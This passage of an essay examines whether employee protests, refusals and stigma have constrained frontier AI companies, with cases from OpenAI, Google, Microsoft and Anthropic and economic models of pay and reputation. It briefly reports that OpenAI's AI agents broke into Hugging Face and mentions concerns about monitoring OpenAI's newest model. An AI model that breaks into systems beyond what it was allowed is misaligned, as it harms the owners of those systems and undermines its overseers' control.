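They also had money to lose if Altman stayed away. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a pending tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Investors might well have withdrawn from the sale if the company had collapsed. The board, by contrast, had a stated duty to humanity, not to shareholders.

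Many people no doubt signed because they admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. Others may have signed because everyone around them had. Once about 95% of the staff had signed, colleagues could easily notice a missing name. If that pressure mattered, professional disapproval worked in the company's favour, and people felt less strongly than the number of signatures suggests.

The case is strong evidence that scarce staff can force a decision within days. It also gives reason to doubt that they will use that power for caution, because these employees used it to overrule directors who had the authority to put safety before profit.

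### Former employees and the law

Critics of OpenAI who could not threaten to withhold their work tried other methods. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Thirteen people, some of whom had already left, could hardly hurt the company by quitting, and most of what they asked for depended on its goodwill.

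In April 2025 at least nine former OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the company's plan to become a for-profit business outside the nonprofit's control. Fortune reports that the letter came less than two weeks after twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees could no longer withhold their labour, but the attorneys general could have blocked the plan. It is impossible to separate the letter's effect from that of Musk's lawsuit and the many other objections. Still, the episode suggests that people who refuse can keep some influence after they leave, if the law gives somebody else the power to act on what they say.

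### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California to demand that the company drop it. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the next day, then more the following week, for a total of about 50 by the organisers' count. Google said that everyone it dismissed had helped disrupt the offices, while the organisers said that some had only watched.

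The protesters were probably easy to replace. Google had announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, so it could manage without 50 people. They had also disrupted work rather than threatening to resign, which gave the company a reason to dismiss them other than their opinions.

Google employees with scarcer skills later tried a quieter form of protest. In May 2024, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its ties with military organisations. In August, Time magazine reported that they had received no meaningful response. DeepMind did not punish them, but it had little reason to give way to such a small share of its staff when they had not threatened to leave.

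On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise not to build weapons, which it had made in June 2018 to end the Maven dispute. Demis Hassabis, who had once advised researchers to "vote with their feet", and another executive explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Some employees complained on internal message boards, but no large group is known to have resigned. The people who had won the promise could not enforce it, partly because many of them had left Google.

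At Microsoft, a group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In April 2025 two employees interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary celebrations, and the company ended both their jobs within days. In August it dismissed four more after protests at its headquarters, including a sit-in in the office of its president, Brad Smith.

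A month later Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith said a review had found evidence supporting parts of that reporting, and that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other business with Israel continued. The protests probably helped keep the subject in the news, but Smith credited the journalists. Microsoft could also present the decision as enforcing its existing terms, which made it easier to make a concession without appearing to reward the people it had just dismissed.

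### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar restrictions.

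Anthropic's management had set these limits itself, so employees did not have to force it to. But Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million, while the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was around $32 billion. If each researcher's departure would cost it $5 million, losing 40 would cost as much as the contract's maximum value. Offending the Pentagon was therefore a smaller financial risk than offending its researchers, at least until the government threatened its other business. But the company's leaders shared the researchers' view, so nobody can tell how much difference the researchers made.

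### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on its first day and later more than 1,300. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

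The statement's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to check whether a rival company or country has slowed down. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories did not promise to refuse any work. ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), therefore overstates their request.

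The signatories would have been very hard to replace. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and at least five of Anthropic's co-founders, including Dario Amodei, who runs the company. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Meta declined to comment.

With that much support from above, an employee risked nothing by signing, and the statement put no pressure on her employer. Nobody threatened to leave, so p is zero in the leverage calculation. The statement's demand was addressed to the government, and the companies could agree with it while they kept training models.

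The statement may still have had some effect on the people who signed it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. An engineer who had worried in private could now see that more than a thousand others, including her managers, worried too. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in his comment why this had not led anyone to stop. Going slower would give people time, he wrote, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

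The American government had not granted the request in any obvious way by the end of October. Six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in September. They promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. These measures may reduce accidents, but they don't provide a way to slow development in several countries at once.

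### A cancelled donation and OpenAI's policies

OpenAI's employees had more success with a narrower demand. In 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour the AI industry. Super PACs are political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

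*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the company's politics for employees on 1 June. The post stated that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in an internal message that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying he felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

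In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance, which is less than 1% of what Brockman had already given to Leading the Future. Leading the Future also had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, so the employees cut its funding from these two sources by a quarter, from $100 million to $75 million.

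OpenAI's position on regulation also changed. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Curi reports that researchers and other employees say they helped bring this about. More broadly, she finds that a small group of elite researchers has gained extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other leading companies because their skills are very scarce. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

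OpenAI's executives explain the change differently. A spokesperson told Curi that the company debates a lot internally, but bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Other people close to the companies said that executives were adapting to a public backlash and a series of safety incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, shaping the rules made more sense than opposing them all.

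The dates help to judge between these explanations in Brockman's case. The Hugging Face break-in cannot have been his reason, because he wrote to staff in June and OpenAI disclosed it only in July. He also mentioned the effect on employees. The wider public backlash may have contributed, since it was one reason the fund had become an embarrassment. The timing of the two bills is consistent with either explanation. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence over policy, and a company would rather say that it followed the evidence than that it gave in to its staff.

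### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on or shortly before 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal first reported it. Some later reports can give the impression that this happened on 9 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) begins with what OpenAI said "on Friday", 9 October, when the company publicly defended its decision. The researchers had published a letter the day before, and Korbak wrote that week that OpenAI had called him to a meeting the previous week and had a guard walk him out.

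Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the reasons each side gave.

| Person | Reason given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A pattern of misconduct and several violations of its rules on sensitive information |
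| Korbak | OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email; she says it gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests |

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check its account. The three researchers deny that they leaked to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model, which it had written about in September. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken rules that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who had caused it less trouble.

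By their own account, the three researchers had not refused to do anything. But the case matters for people who might, because colleagues who don't know what is allowed may avoid even things that are. In their letter, the researchers said that current employees were now afraid to speak. Twenty Democratic members of Congress later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

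The dismissals also suggest that rare skills protect some people better than others. Few people can do what Korbak and Balesni did, but a company could lose them without delaying its next model. Losing three leaders of a large training run would probably harm it much more.

### Which demands succeeded

The table compares the main campaigns. How easily a company could have replaced the people involved is a rough judgement in every case.

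| Campaign | Demand | Who asked | Replaceable? | Core revenue at stake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018–19 | Drop immigration and military work | Small groups of staff | Mostly | Partly, in the case of JEDI | Refused |
| Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling face recognition to police | About 450 staff | Mostly | No | Refused; pause two years later |
| Amazon, 2019 | Climate plan; end oil and gas work | Over 8,700 staff | Not all at once | Only for oil and gas | Plan granted, the rest refused |
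| OpenAI, 2023 | Restore Altman | Nearly all staff | No | No; it protected revenue | Granted in five days |
| Google, 2024 | End Project Nimbus | Dozens of protesters | Mostly | Yes | Refused; about 50 dismissed |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | End military ties | Nearly 200 staff | With difficulty | Partly | No meaningful response |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End Israeli military contracts | Small groups of staff | Mostly | Partly | Several dismissed; one unit lost some services |
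| OpenAI, 2026 | Stop funding a super PAC | Researchers and other staff | With difficulty | No | Second $25 million cancelled |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government tools to pace AI | Over 1,000 staff and executives | No | Not yet | Endorsed by two companies |

Employers made concessions mostly when doing so cost them little. Amazon's promise was not due until 2040, and Brockman's $25 million came from his own money. No company in the table gave up an important source of revenue because its employees objected. Even a demand that would cost the employer little can fail if only a few replaceable people make it, as happened with the 2018 letters at Microsoft and Amazon.

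Being hard to replace seems to help employees win their demands, but it did not help DeepMind's researchers, who wrote a letter and kept working. OpenAI's staff in 2023 threatened to leave together and had jobs to go to. It is difficult to say which advantage mattered most, because they were also numerous and hard to replace, and their demand suited the investors.

The table can mislead because it leaves out private successes, such as an engineer persuading her manager to drop a project, which journalists don't usually hear about. It also counts promises as successes, even though companies may not keep them. According to 经叔's summary, some of the former employees interviewed by New York Magazine said that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. Even published promises may not last. Google's promise about weapons did not, and neither did Anthropic's pledge to halt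 development if it could not control the risks.

### Refusing to build more capable models

No group of employees at a frontier company is publicly known to have refused to build more capable models. Some individuals have refused, including Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested shares to leave Anthropic. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 intended to build the same kind of models at Microsoft.

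Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and early 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. They are the best-known group to leave a frontier company over safety. They may have made the field more careful, but they also created another frontier company to compete with the existing ones.

OpenAI paused some of its model development after the break-in at Hugging Face. The members of Congress who wrote to Altman in October asked him to keep the pause until there was independent oversight. The company made the decision to pause. Employees may have argued for it, but they are not reported to have stopped work to bring it about.

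The record therefore doesn't show what would happen if the scarcest employees asked a frontier company to give up its main product. The leverage calculation suggests that a single company would refuse. Researchers could get around this with a conditional pledge, promising to stop work on more capable models only once, say, 200 pretraining specialists at each leading company had made the same promise. Nobody would have to resign alone, and no company would lose its specialists while its main rivals kept theirs. The organisers would have to keep the names secret until enough people had signed, and some signatories might back out when the pledge took effect, particularly if their employers offered them a few million dollars to do so.

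## Whether high pay weakens or strengthens the stigma

The refusal rule treats stigma as fixed, whatever the job pays. But colleagues and the public may judge a researcher who earns $2 million a year differently from one who earns $200,000. High pay could make the work look more respectable, or make the people who do it look greedy.

### How strong the stigma is in 2026

More Americans dislike AI than like it. Fortune (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. Young adults trust few of the industry's leaders. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey in which 69% of people aged 18 to 34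 did not trust Sam Altman to act responsibly on AI.

These polls cover AI, its makers and a few famous executives. No published survey seems to have measured whether the public or other AI researchers think less of an ordinary engineer for working at a frontier company.

In 2026, students at several American universities booed graduation speakers who mentioned AI (설, 2026). The Korean headline, *취업도 안 되는데 AI 자랑하냐*, means roughly "We can't even get jobs and you're boasting about AI?" Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. A student angry about the job market may resent AI companies and still apply to one, because they are among the few employers offering graduates high pay.

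Campaigners mostly address the public. Irreplaceable called on people to join its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October, with partners including a nurses' union and the Women's March. In his open letter, Yoshua Bengio did ask researchers to leave, but he did not judge those who stay.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, one employee wrote in the company's internal chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying, according to a New York Times report summarised in Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private belief once they see others doing so. The belief they revealed was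 that AI is dangerous, but hardly anyone said that colleagues who stayed should be ashamed.

Some professional pressure falls on critics instead. In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. A survey on a commercial agency's blog is weak evidence, and this one covered AI workers in general, but the answers suggest that speaking up can damage a reputation more than building the technology does.

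The stigma therefore seems strong against AI executives and weak against researchers, at least among other researchers.

### Colleagues who approve

Pay can weaken stigma by changing who is around to express it. Suppose 40 people in a team of 100 disapprove of building superintelligence. If 30 of them leave and good pay attracts 30 replacements who don't object, only 10 of the 100 disapprove. The next recruit will meet little disapproval at work, even if nobody has changed their mind.

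Anthropic also selects for people who take ethics seriously. The Information reports that Anthropic's behavioural interview carries more weight than those at most firms and focuses more on ethics. The people Anthropic hires therefore probably worry about AI but think working there is a good response. Such people are unlikely to stigmatise one another, and their seriousness may reassure a recruit more than indifference would.

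Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, when it had about 40 staff, and soon felt that the company was not doing what mattered. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls that he could not win arguments with his brilliant colleagues and suppressed his doubts. Money may have had little to do with it, because he had agreed to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity. His account covers one junior job and relies on memory, but admired colleagues could plausibly quiet doubts that a pay rise would not.

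Wealth may also bring prestige. When the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, people posted spoof announcements that Albert Einstein and various athletes had joined too. 新智元 cites an informal count of eight former technology chiefs of start-ups worth over $1 billion who moved to Anthropic. Seven of them gave up management for ordinary technical posts, so they did not move for grander titles. It is hard to tell whether the company's prestige comes from its wealth, its models or its reputation for caution, because all three grew together.

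### Beliefs that suit one's interests

People who profit from a job may come to believe whatever makes it seem acceptable. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of participants materials from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement.

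When participants knew their roles before reading the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Having a stake in the case seems to have affected how people read the evidence more than how they judged evidence they had already read. If this applies to AI, someone who studies the risks before joining a frontier company should be better protected from bias than someone who first reads about them as an employee.

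In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Rafael Di Tella and colleagues let participants take tokens from a partner who might have accepted a side payment at their expense. Participants who could take up to eight tokens took more than those who could take only two, and were more likely to believe that their partner had behaved badly. A researcher at a frontier company has a similar reason to believe, rightly or wrongly, that its competitors are reckless, because that makes her own work look responsible. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that Anthropic portrayed its competitors this way.

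High pay could also make such self-deception unnecessary. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Later, on a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 rated the task's enjoyability at 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for those who had told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students did not need to persuade themselves that the task was fun. A 2024 replication of a related experiment in 39 laboratories cast doubt on part of the theory behind this explanation, though it did not vary pay.

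Safety researchers at frontier companies do not seem to have persuaded themselves that AI is safe. Evan Hubinger, who fears that AI could kill everyone, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). If self-interest biases people like him, it probably biases their judgment of whether their staying makes things better, which is harder to check and less embarrassing to get wrong.

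### How pay affects a reputation

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled how pay affects reputation in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). People in their model differ in how much they care about doing good and about money. Observers can see what someone does and what she is paid, but not why she does it.

Suppose a researcher is unusually keen to join a company that claims to make AI safe. If the job pays nothing, observers conclude that she cares about safety. If it pays a lot, they suspect that she might simply like money. When the two motives vary equally and independently among people, and follow bell curves, the share of her unusual keenness that observers put down to concern for safety is

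1/(1 + y²)

where y is pay. A y of 1 is the pay at which differences in greed affect people's keenness as much as differences in conscience do. The share is then one half. At three times that pay it is one tenth. She may care about safety as much as ever, but her job no longer shows it.

Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Myers similarly found that payments did less to encourage volunteering among Vermont firefighters who cared more about their image.

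High pay has a different effect if people disapprove of the job. Suppose candidates' scruples are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the least scrupulous accept first. The table shows what observers can infer as higher pay persuades more candidates to accept.

| Candidates who accept | Average scruples of those who accept | Average scruples of those who refuse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 60 | 50 |
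| 50% | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 50 |

When pay is low, only the least scrupulous accept the job, so accepting it reflects badly on them. When pay is very high, nearly everyone accepts, so accepting reveals little about a person's character, while refusing suggests unusual principle. Higher pay therefore replaces disgrace for accepting with honour for refusing. The gap in reputation between people who accept and people who refuse stays the same, so refusing is no less attractive socially.

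An even spread of scruples produces this exact result, but with a bell curve the gap grows from about 1.6 standard deviations when half the candidates accept to about 2.5 when only 2% refuse. Very high pay could therefore increase the total effect of reputation on the decision, though it would make a campaign that relies on shaming employees less convincing.

Higher pay is also attractive in itself. A 35% increase in lifetime resources is enough to offset an objection of 0.30, so it would make a researcher more likely to refuse only if it also widened the gap in reputation by more than 0.30 on the same scale. The company might well have to pay an absurd amount before that happened.

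### Amodei's worry about new recruits

In August 2026, Axios cited a source who said Amodei had expressed concern about new staff joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. That one line started a public argument about why people join the company. According to The Next Web, people online quickly pointed out that Anthropic paid the industry's highest salaries.

Six days after the Axios report, 新智元 presented the line as a warning Amodei had given inside the company that more and more people were coming for the money, but Axios had not reported that the number was growing. Axios's follow-up on 24 August, by Mills, again cited an unnamed source, who may have been the same person. Amodei may well be worried, but there is no public evidence that recruits' motives have changed.

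He had sounded more confident in 2025, when he said that Meta, with its huge offers, was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission (Fortune, 2025). By November 2026 Anthropic's own shares had made hundreds of employees very rich, so its recruits had as much reason as Meta's to pretend to care about a mission.

Anthropic tries to distinguish the two groups in its culture interview. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on a workplace site that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Candidates can rehearse their answers, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anyone can say they would accept a loss, so a good answer is poor evidence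 of motive.

A pledge of equity is better evidence because it costs the candidate money. But when a recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge, he wasn't sure whether his job offer depended on saying yes. If candidates pledge because they think they have to, the company learns little about how generous they are.

Amodei also uses approval to influence other companies. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says competitors have often responded by looking at these practices more closely. This could improve safety at several companies, but it depends on people still wanting to work for one of them, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

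### Money and credibility

Large rewards make almost any statement by an AI employee look suspicious. If she says the technology is safe, she may be protecting her shares. Even if she says it could kill everyone, sceptics may suspect her of advertising its power, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. Wealth can also cause resentment. The personal finance blog Financial Samurai argues that AI workers are in a worse position than bankers were in the 2008 financial crisis, because they are getting rich while their products destroy other people's jobs.

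Someone who gives up the money avoids much of this suspicion. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued against his own interest, for giving prosecutors more power, than when he argued for giving them less. Coxon was in a similar position because he left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested.

But his forfeited equity cannot explain most of the early attention, because his post already had over 115 million views when Axios reported the forfeiture. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the post's reach to senior colleagues who confirmed its claims while keeping their jobs. By paddo's count, the post reached 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

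Giving up the shares did not end doubts about Coxon's motives either. Critics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and some made claims about money from safety campaigners. Planning an announcement is not evidence of bad faith, but critics can always suggest that someone who gives up money wants fame or influence instead.

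### Tobacco research

Scientists who work with tobacco companies have faced disapproval for decades, but early disapproval did not stop many academics from taking the companies' money. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies set up a research fund. By the time it closed in the late 1990s, it had given roughly $280 million to more than 1,000 scientists, many at respected universities.

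Professional bodies later made tobacco money harder to accept. In 1995 the American Thoracic Society's journals stopped publishing research funded by the industry, and the BMJ did the same in 2013. When the University of Nottingham accepted £3.8 million from British American Tobacco in 2000, Richard Smith, then the BMJ's editor, resigned as a professor there, and a team of cancer researchers moved to another university. In 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take money from a foundation that Philip Morris International had promised nearly $1 billion.

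The companies lost respectable partners because of this disapproval, but they still had scientists. By around the time the deans refused its money, Philip Morris International had more than 400 scientists, engineers and technicians working on alternatives to cigarettes. It is unclear whether the company had to pay them extra. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found that chief executives of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned more than comparable executives elsewhere. This fits the idea that employers have to pay more for stigmatised work, but executives are a special case.

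### Oil and gas recruitment

Climate campaigners have tried to keep graduates out of the oil industry. Birkbeck, University of London, barred fossil fuel companies from its careers service in 2022, and several other British universities did the same. In the United States, the number of undergraduates studying petroleum engineering fell about 75% between 2014 and 2023, according to figures kept by Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech University.

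The fall in student numbers may reflect the oil market rather than stigma. Oil prices collapsed in late 2014 and again in 2020, and companies laid off many engineers. Student numbers had also crashed after oil prices fell in 1986, long before campaigners targeted recruitment.

Pay helps to separate the two explanations. If disapproval had driven students away while companies still wanted as many engineers, pay should have risen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put petroleum engineers' median pay at about $130,000 in 2014 and $136,000 in 2023, a fall of almost a fifth after inflation. Companies therefore seem to have wanted fewer engineers, and though disapproval may have put off some students too, it was probably not the main reason for the decline in students. American crude oil output rose from about 8.8 million to 12.9 million barrels a day over the same period, so the lack of students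 did not hold back production.

### How AI differs

Frontier AI companies depend more on rare skills than tobacco and oil companies do. A tobacco company can sell cigarettes for years without making a scientific discovery, and an oil company can keep existing wells running with the engineers it has. A frontier company that lost most of the people who can lead a large training run would soon fall behind. The same amount of disapproval could therefore harm a frontier company more, if it reached those people.

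A stigma against working at frontier AI companies would have to overcome stronger incentives than the stigma against tobacco money did. A cancer researcher who turned down tobacco money could apply for public grants and keep their laboratory, while a safety researcher who refuses to work at a frontier company may lose most of their pay and access to the models they study.

The justification for working in AI also differs from the justification for working in tobacco. By the time journals rejected tobacco-funded papers, almost no independent scientist doubted that smoking killed people. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control, and many employees of frontier companies believe they are making that less likely. Tobacco scientists who develop products meant to replace cigarettes can make a similar argument, but many health researchers still distrust them. People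 may likewise stop being reassured by an AI company's claim to be reducing the danger if the company keeps breaking its promises.

Stigma against tobacco research also developed slowly. The American Thoracic Society acted 45 years after the first major studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Coxon's post shows that concern about AI can spread much faster, but professional rules and habits usually change more slowly than public attention. Companies that hope to build superintelligence within ten years may succeed before any stigma against their researchers has developed among colleagues.
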